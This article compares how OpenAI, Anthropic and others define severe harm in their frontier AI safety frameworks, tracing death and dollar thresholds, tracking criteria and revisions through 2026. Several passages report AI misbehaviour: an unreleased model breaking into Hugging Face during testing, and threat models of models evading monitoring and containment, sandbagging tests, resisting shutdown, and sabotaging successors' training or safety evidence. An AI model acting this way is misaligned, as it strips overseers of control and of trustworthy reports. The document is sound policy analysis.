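# How frontier AI developers define severe harm: death counts, dollar losses and definitions without figures

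## What is a severity threshold, and what does it do in a safety framework?

A severity threshold is the point at which an AI developer counts a harm as severe or catastrophic. Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses the most serious risks of its models and what it does to limit them. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These companies reserve their heaviest precautions for harm that meets the threshold, so each has to define it, in figures or in words.

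The first framework appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had introduced the idea of such policies earlier in 2023. The British and South Korean governments pushed for more frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where they obtained a voluntary pledge from sixteen companies. Those without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies joined later. An undated METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories with no published framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

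AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text of the pledge under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it arrived at those thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if nothing could bring a risk back under the threshold.

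The Frontier AI Safety Commitments define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "severe". Companies may base their thresholds on what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can check whether a model has crossed them. A company that names a death count and a company that writes "large-scale harm" can therefore both claim to have kept the promise. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, and the UK government (2024) cited AI that helps people build biological and chemical weapons as an example.

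### Severity, likelihood and capability

Suppose someone with a little laboratory training wants to make and release a known pathogen, and asks an AI model for help. Severity here is the number of people who would die if the attack succeeded. Likelihood is the probability that such a person tries and succeeds. Capability is how much useful help the model can give.

All three tend to be called "risk", which makes them easy to confuse, but they can change independently. A new model may be much better than the last one at teaching laboratory work while the pathogen remains just as deadly. A company that blocks dangerous questions and bans suspicious users makes an attack less likely, but doesn't reduce the death toll of an attack that happens anyway.

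Expected harm combines severity and likelihood by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill ten. A severity threshold set in the thousands of deaths still separates the two cases, because the attack is above it and the accident is below.

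A company could in principle limit risk directly, for instance by requiring that its model not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people by more than some fraction of a percentage point. Such a rule would directly limit what people care about, but it would be very hard to apply because there is little data on how often people attempt attacks with AI help and how often they succeed. Most developers instead rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR found these in nine of the twelve frameworks.

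A capability threshold can be defined by a level of skill rather than by deaths or dollars. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, one threshold for cyberattacks is the ability to solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A separate argument is needed to link that level of skill to the damage it could do to a power grid or a hospital.

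Google DeepMind combines capability, likelihood and severity in one sentence. Its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as METR quotes it, is a model that gives attackers with low to medium resources "uplift", resulting in additional "expected harm at severe scale". "Uplift" refers to capability, "expected harm" includes likelihood, and "severe scale" is the severity threshold.

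### From the definition to the safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how the parts fit together, because the company wrote out nearly every step. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it appears not to have published a new version yet.

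In a footnote, OpenAI sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It adds that its wider safety work deals with many lesser harms.

Next the company chooses what to track. A field of AI ability becomes a "Tracked Category", with regular testing and safeguards prepared in advance, only if the risk meets five criteria:

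- There is a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the ability.
- At least one plausible threat model, a described path from the model's ability to a specific harm, reaches the severity in the footnote.
- The outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using existing tools, such as those of 2021.
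- The harm is felt immediately, or is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research met the criteria. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it had tracked under the first version of the framework. It said that the framework is for risks meeting "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. OpenAI did not discuss each criterion, but the sentence cites the footnote with the figures. Applying the severity threshold thus removed a whole field of risk from the framework, along with the duty to test models for that risk under the framework's rules.

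Severity alone does not put a risk on a framework's main list, however. Although a nuclear weapon can kill thousands, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a lesser list of subjects for further research. One reason it gave was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

OpenAI writes a threat model for each field that remains. In the biological case, the attacker is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who gets the model's help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's tests divide the work into five stages: forming the idea, acquiring the agent, multiplying it, preparing it and releasing it. The company fears that terror attacks with known agents will become much more likely and more frequent.

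OpenAI states that result as a change in likelihood, without a death toll. A toll appears only at the next level, Critical, which includes models that help experts devise new agents. OpenAI writes there that an agent as dangerous as those the US Centers for Disease Control puts in its top class could cause "millions of deaths". For the novice with a known pathogen, readers have to infer from the footnote that thousands of casualties could result.

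The capability threshold follows from the threat model. A model reaches the level that OpenAI calls High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so a fact that any search engine would have found that year does not count. The threshold specifies who the model helps and with what kind of task, but not a number of victims.

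Excerpts that METR compiled suggest that other developers had drawn similar lines by the end of 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one threshold at significantly helping people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy such weapons. Magic, which builds coding models, set its threshold at enabling a non-expert to synthesize a viable pandemic agent. These companies describe severe harm differently, yet their thresholds involve people with similarly limited expertise, which suggests that the exact wording of a severity definition has only a weak influence on the capability threshold. Developers also draw on each other's work. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five criteria.

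A company has to use judgement to get from "thousands of deaths" to "a novice with a known pathogen", and OpenAI has published little of its reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, notes that OpenAI had not included how it defined its thresholds. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain this.

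OpenAI then runs automated evaluations with pass marks fixed in advance. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a dangerous request, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. It can add slower studies, such as laboratory trials or probing by outside experts. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

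If it has, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. It may train the model to refuse, monitor for users working towards a weapon, or limit access to people it trusts. It must also protect the model from theft. Staff then report on how well these measures work and how much risk is left. The group recommends whether to go ahead, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. At this stage the company has to consider likelihood again, this time by judging how probable severe harm is with the safeguards in place. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't specify what probability would be low enough.

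### What happens at a release

Before releasing a model, developers assess what it could help people do rather than count deaths. ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 product that can browse the web and run code for its user, was the first OpenAI product rated High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published at launch, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It applied the High rating as a precaution, which activated the safeguards.

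In that report, OpenAI slightly misstates its threshold as help for a novice in creating "severe biological harm", where the framework says "known biological or chemical threats". The report's wording reintroduces severity, but the decision still depended on what the model could do for a novice.

The same holds at the higher level, Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's reason was that Astra, if it has suitable tools and access, can discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks, with no need for step-by-step human direction. OpenAI did not have to show that hundreds of billions of dollars were at stake, because it had decided long before Astra existed that such attacks belonged in the framework. Notebookcheck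 reported that the model stayed at High for biological and chemical risk.

The severity threshold has most of its effect at the start of the framework, when OpenAI decides which risks to test for. A lower threshold, such as the 50 people or $1 billion in California's law, would add threat models that OpenAI's figures exclude. It might also lower some capability thresholds, since an attacker needs less help to kill sixty people than to kill six thousand. The words "severe harm" recur at every stage, however, and scale can matter late in the process. One argument OpenAI would accept for a safeguard is that its monitors can stop malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm".

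### The parts of a severity definition

A severity definition usually includes more than a single number or adjective, and two definitions that look alike can differ in any of their parts.

The most visible part of a severity threshold is the harm to people. Some definitions cover only deaths. OpenAI counts deaths and grave injuries together, so 3,000 grave injuries count the same as 3,000 deaths. It sets the number at "thousands", so readers could disagree about whether 1,500 would qualify.

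Dollar thresholds are harder to compare because "economic damage" and "property loss" cover different things. A cyberattack that stops card payments across a country for a week may destroy almost no property but cost shops, employers and banks an enormous amount in lost business. All of that lost business counts under a definition based on economic damage, but most of it may not count under one based on property loss.

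A threshold may also require the harm to come from a single incident, which keeps losses from separate incidents from being added together. If criminals use an AI model to defraud a million households of $1,000 each, the losses total $1 billion, but no single incident comes close to that amount. OpenAI's footnote does not require a single incident, although its criterion that harm be immediate or beyond remedy may exclude some slow and scattered damage.

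Finally, a definition needs a test of how much the model contributed to the harm. Attackers also use phones, textbooks and search engines, so a chatbot's involvement in a disaster doesn't by itself show that the chatbot caused it. OpenAI covers this outside its footnote, with the "net new" criterion and the comparison with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind counts only harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. Meta, in the framework that METR excerpted, asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would far exceed any of the figures mentioned so far, but it would not meet Meta's test if the attackers could have carried it out just as well with a textbook.

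## Why did OpenAI set the bar at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars?

OpenAI appears to have published only one sentence explaining why its severity threshold is so high. In the same footnote as the figures, the company wrote that it wanted the worst risks to receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". This is a reason to choose a high number, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose thousands of deaths rather than hundreds or tens of thousands. An earlier version of the definition, and the way OpenAI applies the current one, offer a few more clues.

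### From "many individuals" to thousands

The dollar figure is older than the death count. In a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". It added that this included existential risk, which usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. OpenAI (2025) announced in February that a revised framework would include "refinements to our risk thresholds", and version 2 followed in April.

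| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Term defined | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm |
| Harm to people | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Death or grave injury of thousands |
| Economic damage | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Existential risk | Explicitly included | Not mentioned |
| Reason in the footnote | None | A high bar directs attention to the worst risks |

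The 2023 beta said "many" without giving a number, so a reader could reasonably have counted a gas attack that killed sixty people. The 2025 wording, "thousands", gives at least an order of magnitude and clearly excludes such an attack. OpenAI doesn't say whether it raised the bar or had meant thousands all along, though the dollar figure in the beta suggests that it already had very large events in mind.

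The new wording may also cover fewer kinds of harm. "Severe harm" to a person could include financial ruin or lasting psychological damage, while "grave injury" more naturally means bodily damage.

Dropping existential risk makes no difference for a disaster that kills everyone, since that would meet any death threshold. It could matter if people permanently lost control of AI systems that went on running the economy smoothly. Many writers would call that an existential catastrophe, but it might involve no deaths and no measurable economic damage. The beta's wording explicitly covered such a case. Under version 2, someone would have to argue that it would lead to deaths or losses on the required scale.

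In 2023 OpenAI defined a type of risk, which included anything that "could" lead to the harm. That wording excluded very little, because almost any powerful technology could conceivably contribute to many deaths. In 2025 OpenAI instead defined the harm itself and dealt with likelihood elsewhere in the framework.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the older definition as a strict filter. It described its first list of risks, which included persuasion, as an attempt to find the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. At the highest level of persuasion risk, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and OpenAI feared that someone could use it to control nation-states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy. The company attached neither a death count nor a dollar figure to these harms. Version 2 dropped persuasion. It also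 made severity a formal condition for tracking a risk for the first time, and this probably mattered more than the new number in the definition.

### What the stated reason explains

OpenAI explained other choices in more detail. In the beta, it gave a short "rationale for threshold" for each of four risk levels in four categories. It wrote, for example, that helping people with only basic training to create weapons calls for drastic action, especially for biological and chemical weapons, because their materials are easier to get. It also admitted that its levels were "speculative" and would change with further research. It gave no such rationale for the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, lists the main changes without mentioning the figures, and the footnote does not explain them either. Members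 of staff may have explained them in talks or interviews.

The sentence in the footnote makes most sense as an argument about limited attention. Each Tracked Category requires a lot of work on threat models, tests and safeguards. If OpenAI tracked every way a model could help kill fifty people, the list would grow, and the people working on pandemic risks might have less time for that work. OpenAI's other safety work covers lesser harms, so the framework can leave them out without OpenAI ignoring them.

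This is a sensible argument for having a threshold, but it would support 500 deaths or 50,000 equally well. To justify thousands, OpenAI could explain how many more threat models it would have to cover at a lower figure and what resources that would take, or argue that emergency services and governments can cope with disasters up to a certain size, but it does neither in the footnote.

A cutoff also fits awkwardly with the stated aim of giving risks attention in proportion to their magnitude. Under that aim, a risk of 900 deaths would get somewhat less attention than a risk of 2,000, and a risk of two million would get vastly more. With the cutoff, 900 deaths don't count as severe harm, while 2,000 and two million both do. OpenAI's two capability levels don't solve this problem, because they separate models that make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous (High) from models that open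 new ones (Critical), whatever the size of the harm.

OpenAI comes closer to proportionality in two smaller decisions, where it ranks risks by how bad they could get, as its footnote recommends. It prioritizes tests of biological ability over tests of chemical ability because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the biological results as an indicator for both. For the same reason, it prioritizes nuclear risks over radiological ones in its research.

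The two halves of the definition don't seem to come from a single calculation either. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, dividing the dollars by the people gives $100 million per person. The same calculation with California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion gives $20 million. OpenAI probably didn't mean to value a life at $100 million. It wrote the dollar figure in 2023 and the number of people in 2025, and there is no sign that it adjusted one to match the other. As a result, a purely financial disaster has to be enormous to count.

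### Severity in the five criteria

If OpenAI changed the footnote that defines severe harm, it would change what all five of its criteria for a Tracked Category require. Severity is one of the criteria, and it affects the other four. A "plausible" risk needs a causal path to severe harm, and a "measurable" one needs tests of abilities that closely track the potential for severe harm. Whether a risk is "net new" depends partly on the scale of the outcome, and "instantaneous or irremediable" describes how the severe harm occurs.

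Criminals might use a model to shut down one hospital group's computers, causing 300 patients to die. If the threshold were in the hundreds, OpenAI could base a threat model on this attack and test whether its models can break into a hospital network. With a threshold in the thousands, it needs a larger scenario, perhaps simultaneous attacks on hospitals across a country, and would test whether its models can run many attacks at once. The High level for cybersecurity does include removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

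A field of ability meets the severity criterion if it has one plausible threat model that reaches severe harm, even if most misuse in that field would be much smaller. Once the field qualifies, the safeguards cover lesser attacks too. The High level for biology and chemistry has no minimum number of victims, so the framework may give some protection against a poisoning that would kill thirty people, because it belongs to the same field as a pandemic. But it gives no protection against a harm that could kill 900 people if nothing in that harm's field could kill thousands.

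### How "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable" narrow the field

A harm can be large enough and still fail the "net new" criterion, which excludes outcomes that people could already bring about without frontier AI. Whether an outcome counts as new depends heavily on who is acting. A government with a large weapons programme could have killed thousands of people with a pathogen in 2021, so the outcome isn't new if a model helps that government do the same thing at the same cost, but it is new if a model enables a single person with a biology degree to do it.

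OpenAI gives 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, as an example of the date for comparison. If the company compared each model with the one before it, every step might look small, even if the steps added up to a large change. Comparing every model with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem.

OpenAI also does not count a rival's model as an existing tool, so a danger remains "net new" even if another company has already released a model that creates it. OpenAI considers rivals at a later stage. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, though its definition of severe harm stays the same. It can relax them only if it acknowledges the change publicly, judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

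The remaining criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", rules out a slow harm that society could notice and correct, even if it eventually becomes very large. The footnote, by contrast, has no time limit, so thousands of deaths over twenty years could satisfy it.

A pandemic takes months to spread, but it can still qualify if doctors have no vaccine or treatment. OpenAI seems to have had this in mind. Its 2023 description of the worst biological threats mentioned deaths and disruption to public life, and in 2025 it added "few available societal safeguards".

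Fraud is harder to classify. If criminals used AI to steal $300 billion over five years, each victim would feel the loss at once, but the total would become severe only gradually, and banks and police would have time to respond. The theft would meet the dollar threshold, yet OpenAI could reasonably leave the risk out. These two criteria can thus exclude harms many times larger than the figures in the footnote.

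### Why cyberattacks and self-improvement qualify without a death count

OpenAI's table of Tracked Categories gives an order of magnitude for deaths only once, in the Critical row for biology and chemistry, which refers to "millions of deaths". That figure was already in the 2023 beta, so it is older than the threshold of thousands, and it is about a thousand times higher. It shows that biology easily meets the threshold, but it can't explain why OpenAI chose thousands. No row gives a dollar figure, although economic damage would seem the natural measure for cyberattacks.

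OpenAI describes two routes to severe harm in cybersecurity. At the High level, it worries that models could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". The danger would come from the number of attacks, even if each was no worse than those companies already face. At the Critical level, a single person or group might cause a "catastrophe" by hacking military or industrial systems. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that the ability to break into all software "would" lead to catastrophe, but in 2025 it weakened this to "could". It did not estimate the deaths or losses in either version.

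OpenAI also tracks hacking because a model that can hack and work for long periods without human direction might get around the company's own monitoring and containment. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. In this case, the cyberattack itself may do little damage, and the severe harm would come from whatever the model or its users do next.

AI self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research, is even harder to link to a number of deaths or dollars. OpenAI rates a model High if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their work in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI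 fears that new abilities and dangers would then appear faster than its staff could identify and control them, and that people might lose control of the AI system.

OpenAI defends the category by calling this risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". That description addresses most of the criteria, but it makes the severity figures hard to apply, because it is difficult to show that hard-to-predict consequences would include thousands of casualties.

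There is still a good case for tracking self-improvement. If OpenAI waited for a reliable estimate of the death toll, people might already have lost control by the time it had one. OpenAI presents the High level as an early milestone because it needs time to build up its safety research and security before a model reaches Critical. But the same argument could justify tracking other risks whose harm is serious but hard to count. OpenAI appears to have judged self-improvement on how new and irreversible it could be, and to have assumed that the harm would be large enough to meet the bar.

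This choice looks less consistent when compared with OpenAI's lesser list, the Research Categories. Some abilities are on that list because they cause no direct harm and their main danger is that they could weaken safeguards. One is "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Self-improvement is also an indirect danger, but OpenAI tracks it fully.

OpenAI's definition of another ability on the lesser list, "autonomous replication and adaptation", shows that the company is willing to add separate harms together. A model with this ability could survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". A thousand crimes with a few victims each could therefore reach the threshold. OpenAI keeps this risk on the lesser list because its threat models are not mature enough, not because the harm is too scattered.

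*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of version 2 posted on the website GreaterWrong, calls the High level for cybersecurity vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also points out that OpenAI doesn't say whether a model at the High level for biology would enable 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or all of them. That share greatly affects the number of attacks, and the severity threshold doesn't specify it.

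The same critique includes an argument for worrying less about a high bar. If a company runs a model on its own servers, small-scale misuse will probably happen first, and the company can notice it and withdraw the model before anything larger occurs. This argument seems reasonable for many kinds of cybercrime, where attackers tend to repeat methods that work. It is much weaker for a contagious pathogen, because the first successful attack could kill thousands.

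### The revision announced in 2026

OpenAI may change its current definition of severe harm. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin called this "rewriting" and reported OpenAI as saying that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

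Two events prompted the change. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models through rewards.

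OpenAI said the revised framework would bring together monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, but did not mention the definition of severe harm. The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to tighten its rules even though the harm was far below its threshold, so the company does respond to smaller events when they reveal a weakness in its safeguards.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but it appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, its link to the framework still led to the April 2025 announcement. It released the model two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) again referred to the Critical level "under our Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts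 from 7 October to 9 November.

The April 2025 definition therefore seems to remain in force, and lower figures in the law don't necessarily require OpenAI to change it. OpenAI reserved the right to use different definitions of catastrophic risk in the Preparedness Framework when it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The latter is a separate document connected with the company's legal duties.

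## Why does Anthropic's own policy give no figures?

Both figures in OpenAI's definition first appeared in an Anthropic policy. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as an example of the catastrophes it wanted to prevent. OpenAI used the same dollar figure three months later and added "thousands" in April 2025. By then Anthropic had dropped both figures. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic" in its "plain meaning" and indicates scale by comparison, most concretely with COVID-19.

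OpenAI may have borrowed the numbers, or both companies may have taken them from the same discussions. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, for "substantial advice" on its policy, but it didn't explain where the figures came from or why it chose them.

### What version 1.0 counted as a catastrophe

Anthropic defined catastrophic risks as "large-scale devastation" that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. It introduced its figures with "for example", and a footnote referred to events "of the magnitude of" thousands of deaths. These phrases give a rough scale rather than a cutoff. An attack that killed fifty people would fall well below it, but readers could disagree about whether one that killed 900 qualified. Anthropic added that the worst catastrophes could be much larger than its examples.

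"Directly caused" includes harm that people do with a model's help. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2023) included terrorists or governments who use a model to create bioweapons, as well as models that act autonomously against their designers' intentions. The footnote excluded harm from "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role". A pandemic that terrorists started with a model's help would therefore count. If AI put millions of people out of work and the unrest grew into a civil war, the deaths probably would not count, however many there were.

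Anthropic judged whether a harm would have happened anyway by looking at what people could do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from this baseline because a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's own acceptable. OpenAI later used a similar "net new" criterion.

Anthropic used this definition of catastrophe to set its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which determine how strong a model's safeguards must be. An ASL-1 model obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, and an ASL-2 model showed early signs of the abilities needed to cause one. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic also sketched a possible ASL-4, which it warned was speculative, for models that "could cause millions of deaths" if a company deployed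 them without safeguards. Still, in 2023 it described both its basic threshold and a higher one in numbers of deaths.

### How the figures disappeared

Anthropic removed the figures in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October. The company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of "catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but it no longer defined the term, which does not appear among the glossary's twelve entries.

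In the same document, Anthropic promised to record any differences from the previous version in a changelog. The changelog is about two pages long and covers "the most notable changes", from the frequency of tests to the duties of the officer in charge of the policy, but it does not mention the definition.

The new weapons threshold had no minimum scale either. A model crossed it by significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Read literally, that covers a crude poison that could kill ten people as well as a pandemic virus. Anthropic said in a footnote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a list of specific abilities that concerned it, treated the list as sensitive, and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. Anthropic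 may therefore have set a more exact threshold in private, though the list described abilities rather than death tolls.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a higher weapons threshold in March 2025, and version 2.2 (2025) kept it two months later. A model would reach this threshold if it enabled people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected such a model to require ASL-4 safeguards. In 2023 it had associated ASL-4 with millions of deaths, but the new threshold defined the corresponding danger by the attackers' skill.

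Anthropic still used figures for AI systems that speed up AI research. It estimated that effective computing power, a measure that includes better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. A model would cross the upper research threshold if it led to two years of such growth in a single year, an increase of roughly 1,000-fold.

Without a figure for harm, Anthropic also needed other reasons to leave risks out. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit a specific definition of severe harm, whereas Anthropic left it out because the company did not yet understand the ability well enough. Anthropic put cyberattacks on a watch list because it could not yet tell where to set the threshold.

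### The plain-meaning footnote

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, restored a loose definition. In a footnote, the company writes that it generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition". Anthropic addresses laws that set specific thresholds, such as California's SB 53, in separate documents, and its website lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside the policy. The footnote is unchanged in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest.

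The examples don't fit well with the phrase "plain meaning". In ordinary English, a flood that kills 5,000 people is a catastrophe, but it isn't an existential threat and doesn't destabilize global systems. The threshold may be lower than it was in 2023 if the ordinary meaning applies, but it is far higher if the examples set it. The examples probably deserve more weight, since Anthropic refers to the "most severe" harms, but "generally" and "such as" allow either reading.

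The footnote does not require a model to directly cause the harm. It also does not exclude broader societal processes, and "destabilization of global systems" seems to describe some of them. A civil war that followed mass unemployment might therefore count in 2026, although it probably would not have in 2023. OpenAI removed existential risk from its definition in 2025, while Anthropic made it the leading example in 2026.

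### Comparisons in place of figures

Anthropic indicates how bad each danger could be in a table of capability thresholds. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, has four such thresholds. Here is their severity language next to that of version 3.4:

| Danger | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Same |
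| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19 |
| Sabotage by AI systems | "Substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe" | Same |
| Automated research | Threats to international security, or rapid disruption of the global balance of power | Same |

COVID-19 is the only past event in the table. Unlike a death count, it combines deaths with lost income, closed schools and overloaded hospitals, so nobody has to convert one kind of damage into another. But it is imprecise. Governments have reported about seven million deaths from the disease, and most estimates of the true toll are at least twice as high. The damage also depended on lockdowns, vaccines and the length of the pandemic. Two biologists could easily disagree about whether a pathogen that would kill two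 million people in six months is "comparable".

Even so, the comparison gives an order of magnitude, the same "millions of deaths" that Anthropic suggested for ASL-4 in 2023 and that OpenAI mentions at its Critical level for biology. The policy makes no comparison for known weapons, so readers have to go back to the footnote to work out what "catastrophic damages" means.

Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. The current wording probably dates from then, because the changelog for version 3.4 lists no change to it. In version 3.1, a model had to "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team with experts. Now it has to replace the scarce expertise that is the main obstacle to such weapons, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy one without recruiting a world-leading specialist. This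 requires more of the model, but the policy no longer requires the weapon to be far worse than COVID-19.

A model that gave experts a lot of help with a pathogen much worse than COVID-19, but could not replace a top specialist, would therefore have crossed the threshold in version 3.1 but would not cross it now. The reverse is true of a model that could fully replace the specialist, but only for a pathogen about as bad as COVID-19.

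Anthropic wrote on its policy page that the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". In a passage from the safety report for its model Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic calls the change a clarification and argues that its earlier reasons for placing models below the threshold still apply. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, notes that this is Anthropic's own judgment and that outside reviewers or regulators may disagree. Anthropic is probably right if its earlier reasons were about what the models could not do, since the new ability requirement looks stricter. But an argument that a weapon would be no worse than COVID-19 would no longer work. Neither passage mentions the comparison with COVID-19.

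Anthropic gives numbers for the other parts of this threshold, but not for the damage. Its example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs. The world-leading specialists number in the hundreds, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The sabotage threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Anthropic's main near-term worry is that a system inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The tampering might hurt nobody at the time, but if it raised the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by one percentage point, the expected harm would be a million deaths. Severity therefore depends partly on how much the sabotage raises the likelihood of disaster, and Anthropic doesn't specify how large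 an increase is "substantial".

The harm Anthropic has in mind from automated research is political. A government or company that suddenly moved far ahead in a field such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself could upset the balance of power without killing anyone. Anthropic measures the ability to automate research in some detail, but there is no similar calculation for a shift in the balance of power. One test in version 3.1 is whether AI progress runs at double the rate the company would expect without AI's help. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

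Anthropic's commitments also differ between these thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company commits to at least ASL-3 protections at both weapons thresholds. At the sabotage threshold, it promises to describe its models' capabilities and how it monitors them.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

Anthropic attached the plain-meaning footnote to a sentence about keeping the policy focused on the risks the company prioritizes most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". This explains why Anthropic did not adopt California's figures of 50 people or $1 billion, but not why it has no figure of its own. SB 53 also can't explain why the old figures disappeared in October 2024, because California passed the law almost a year later.

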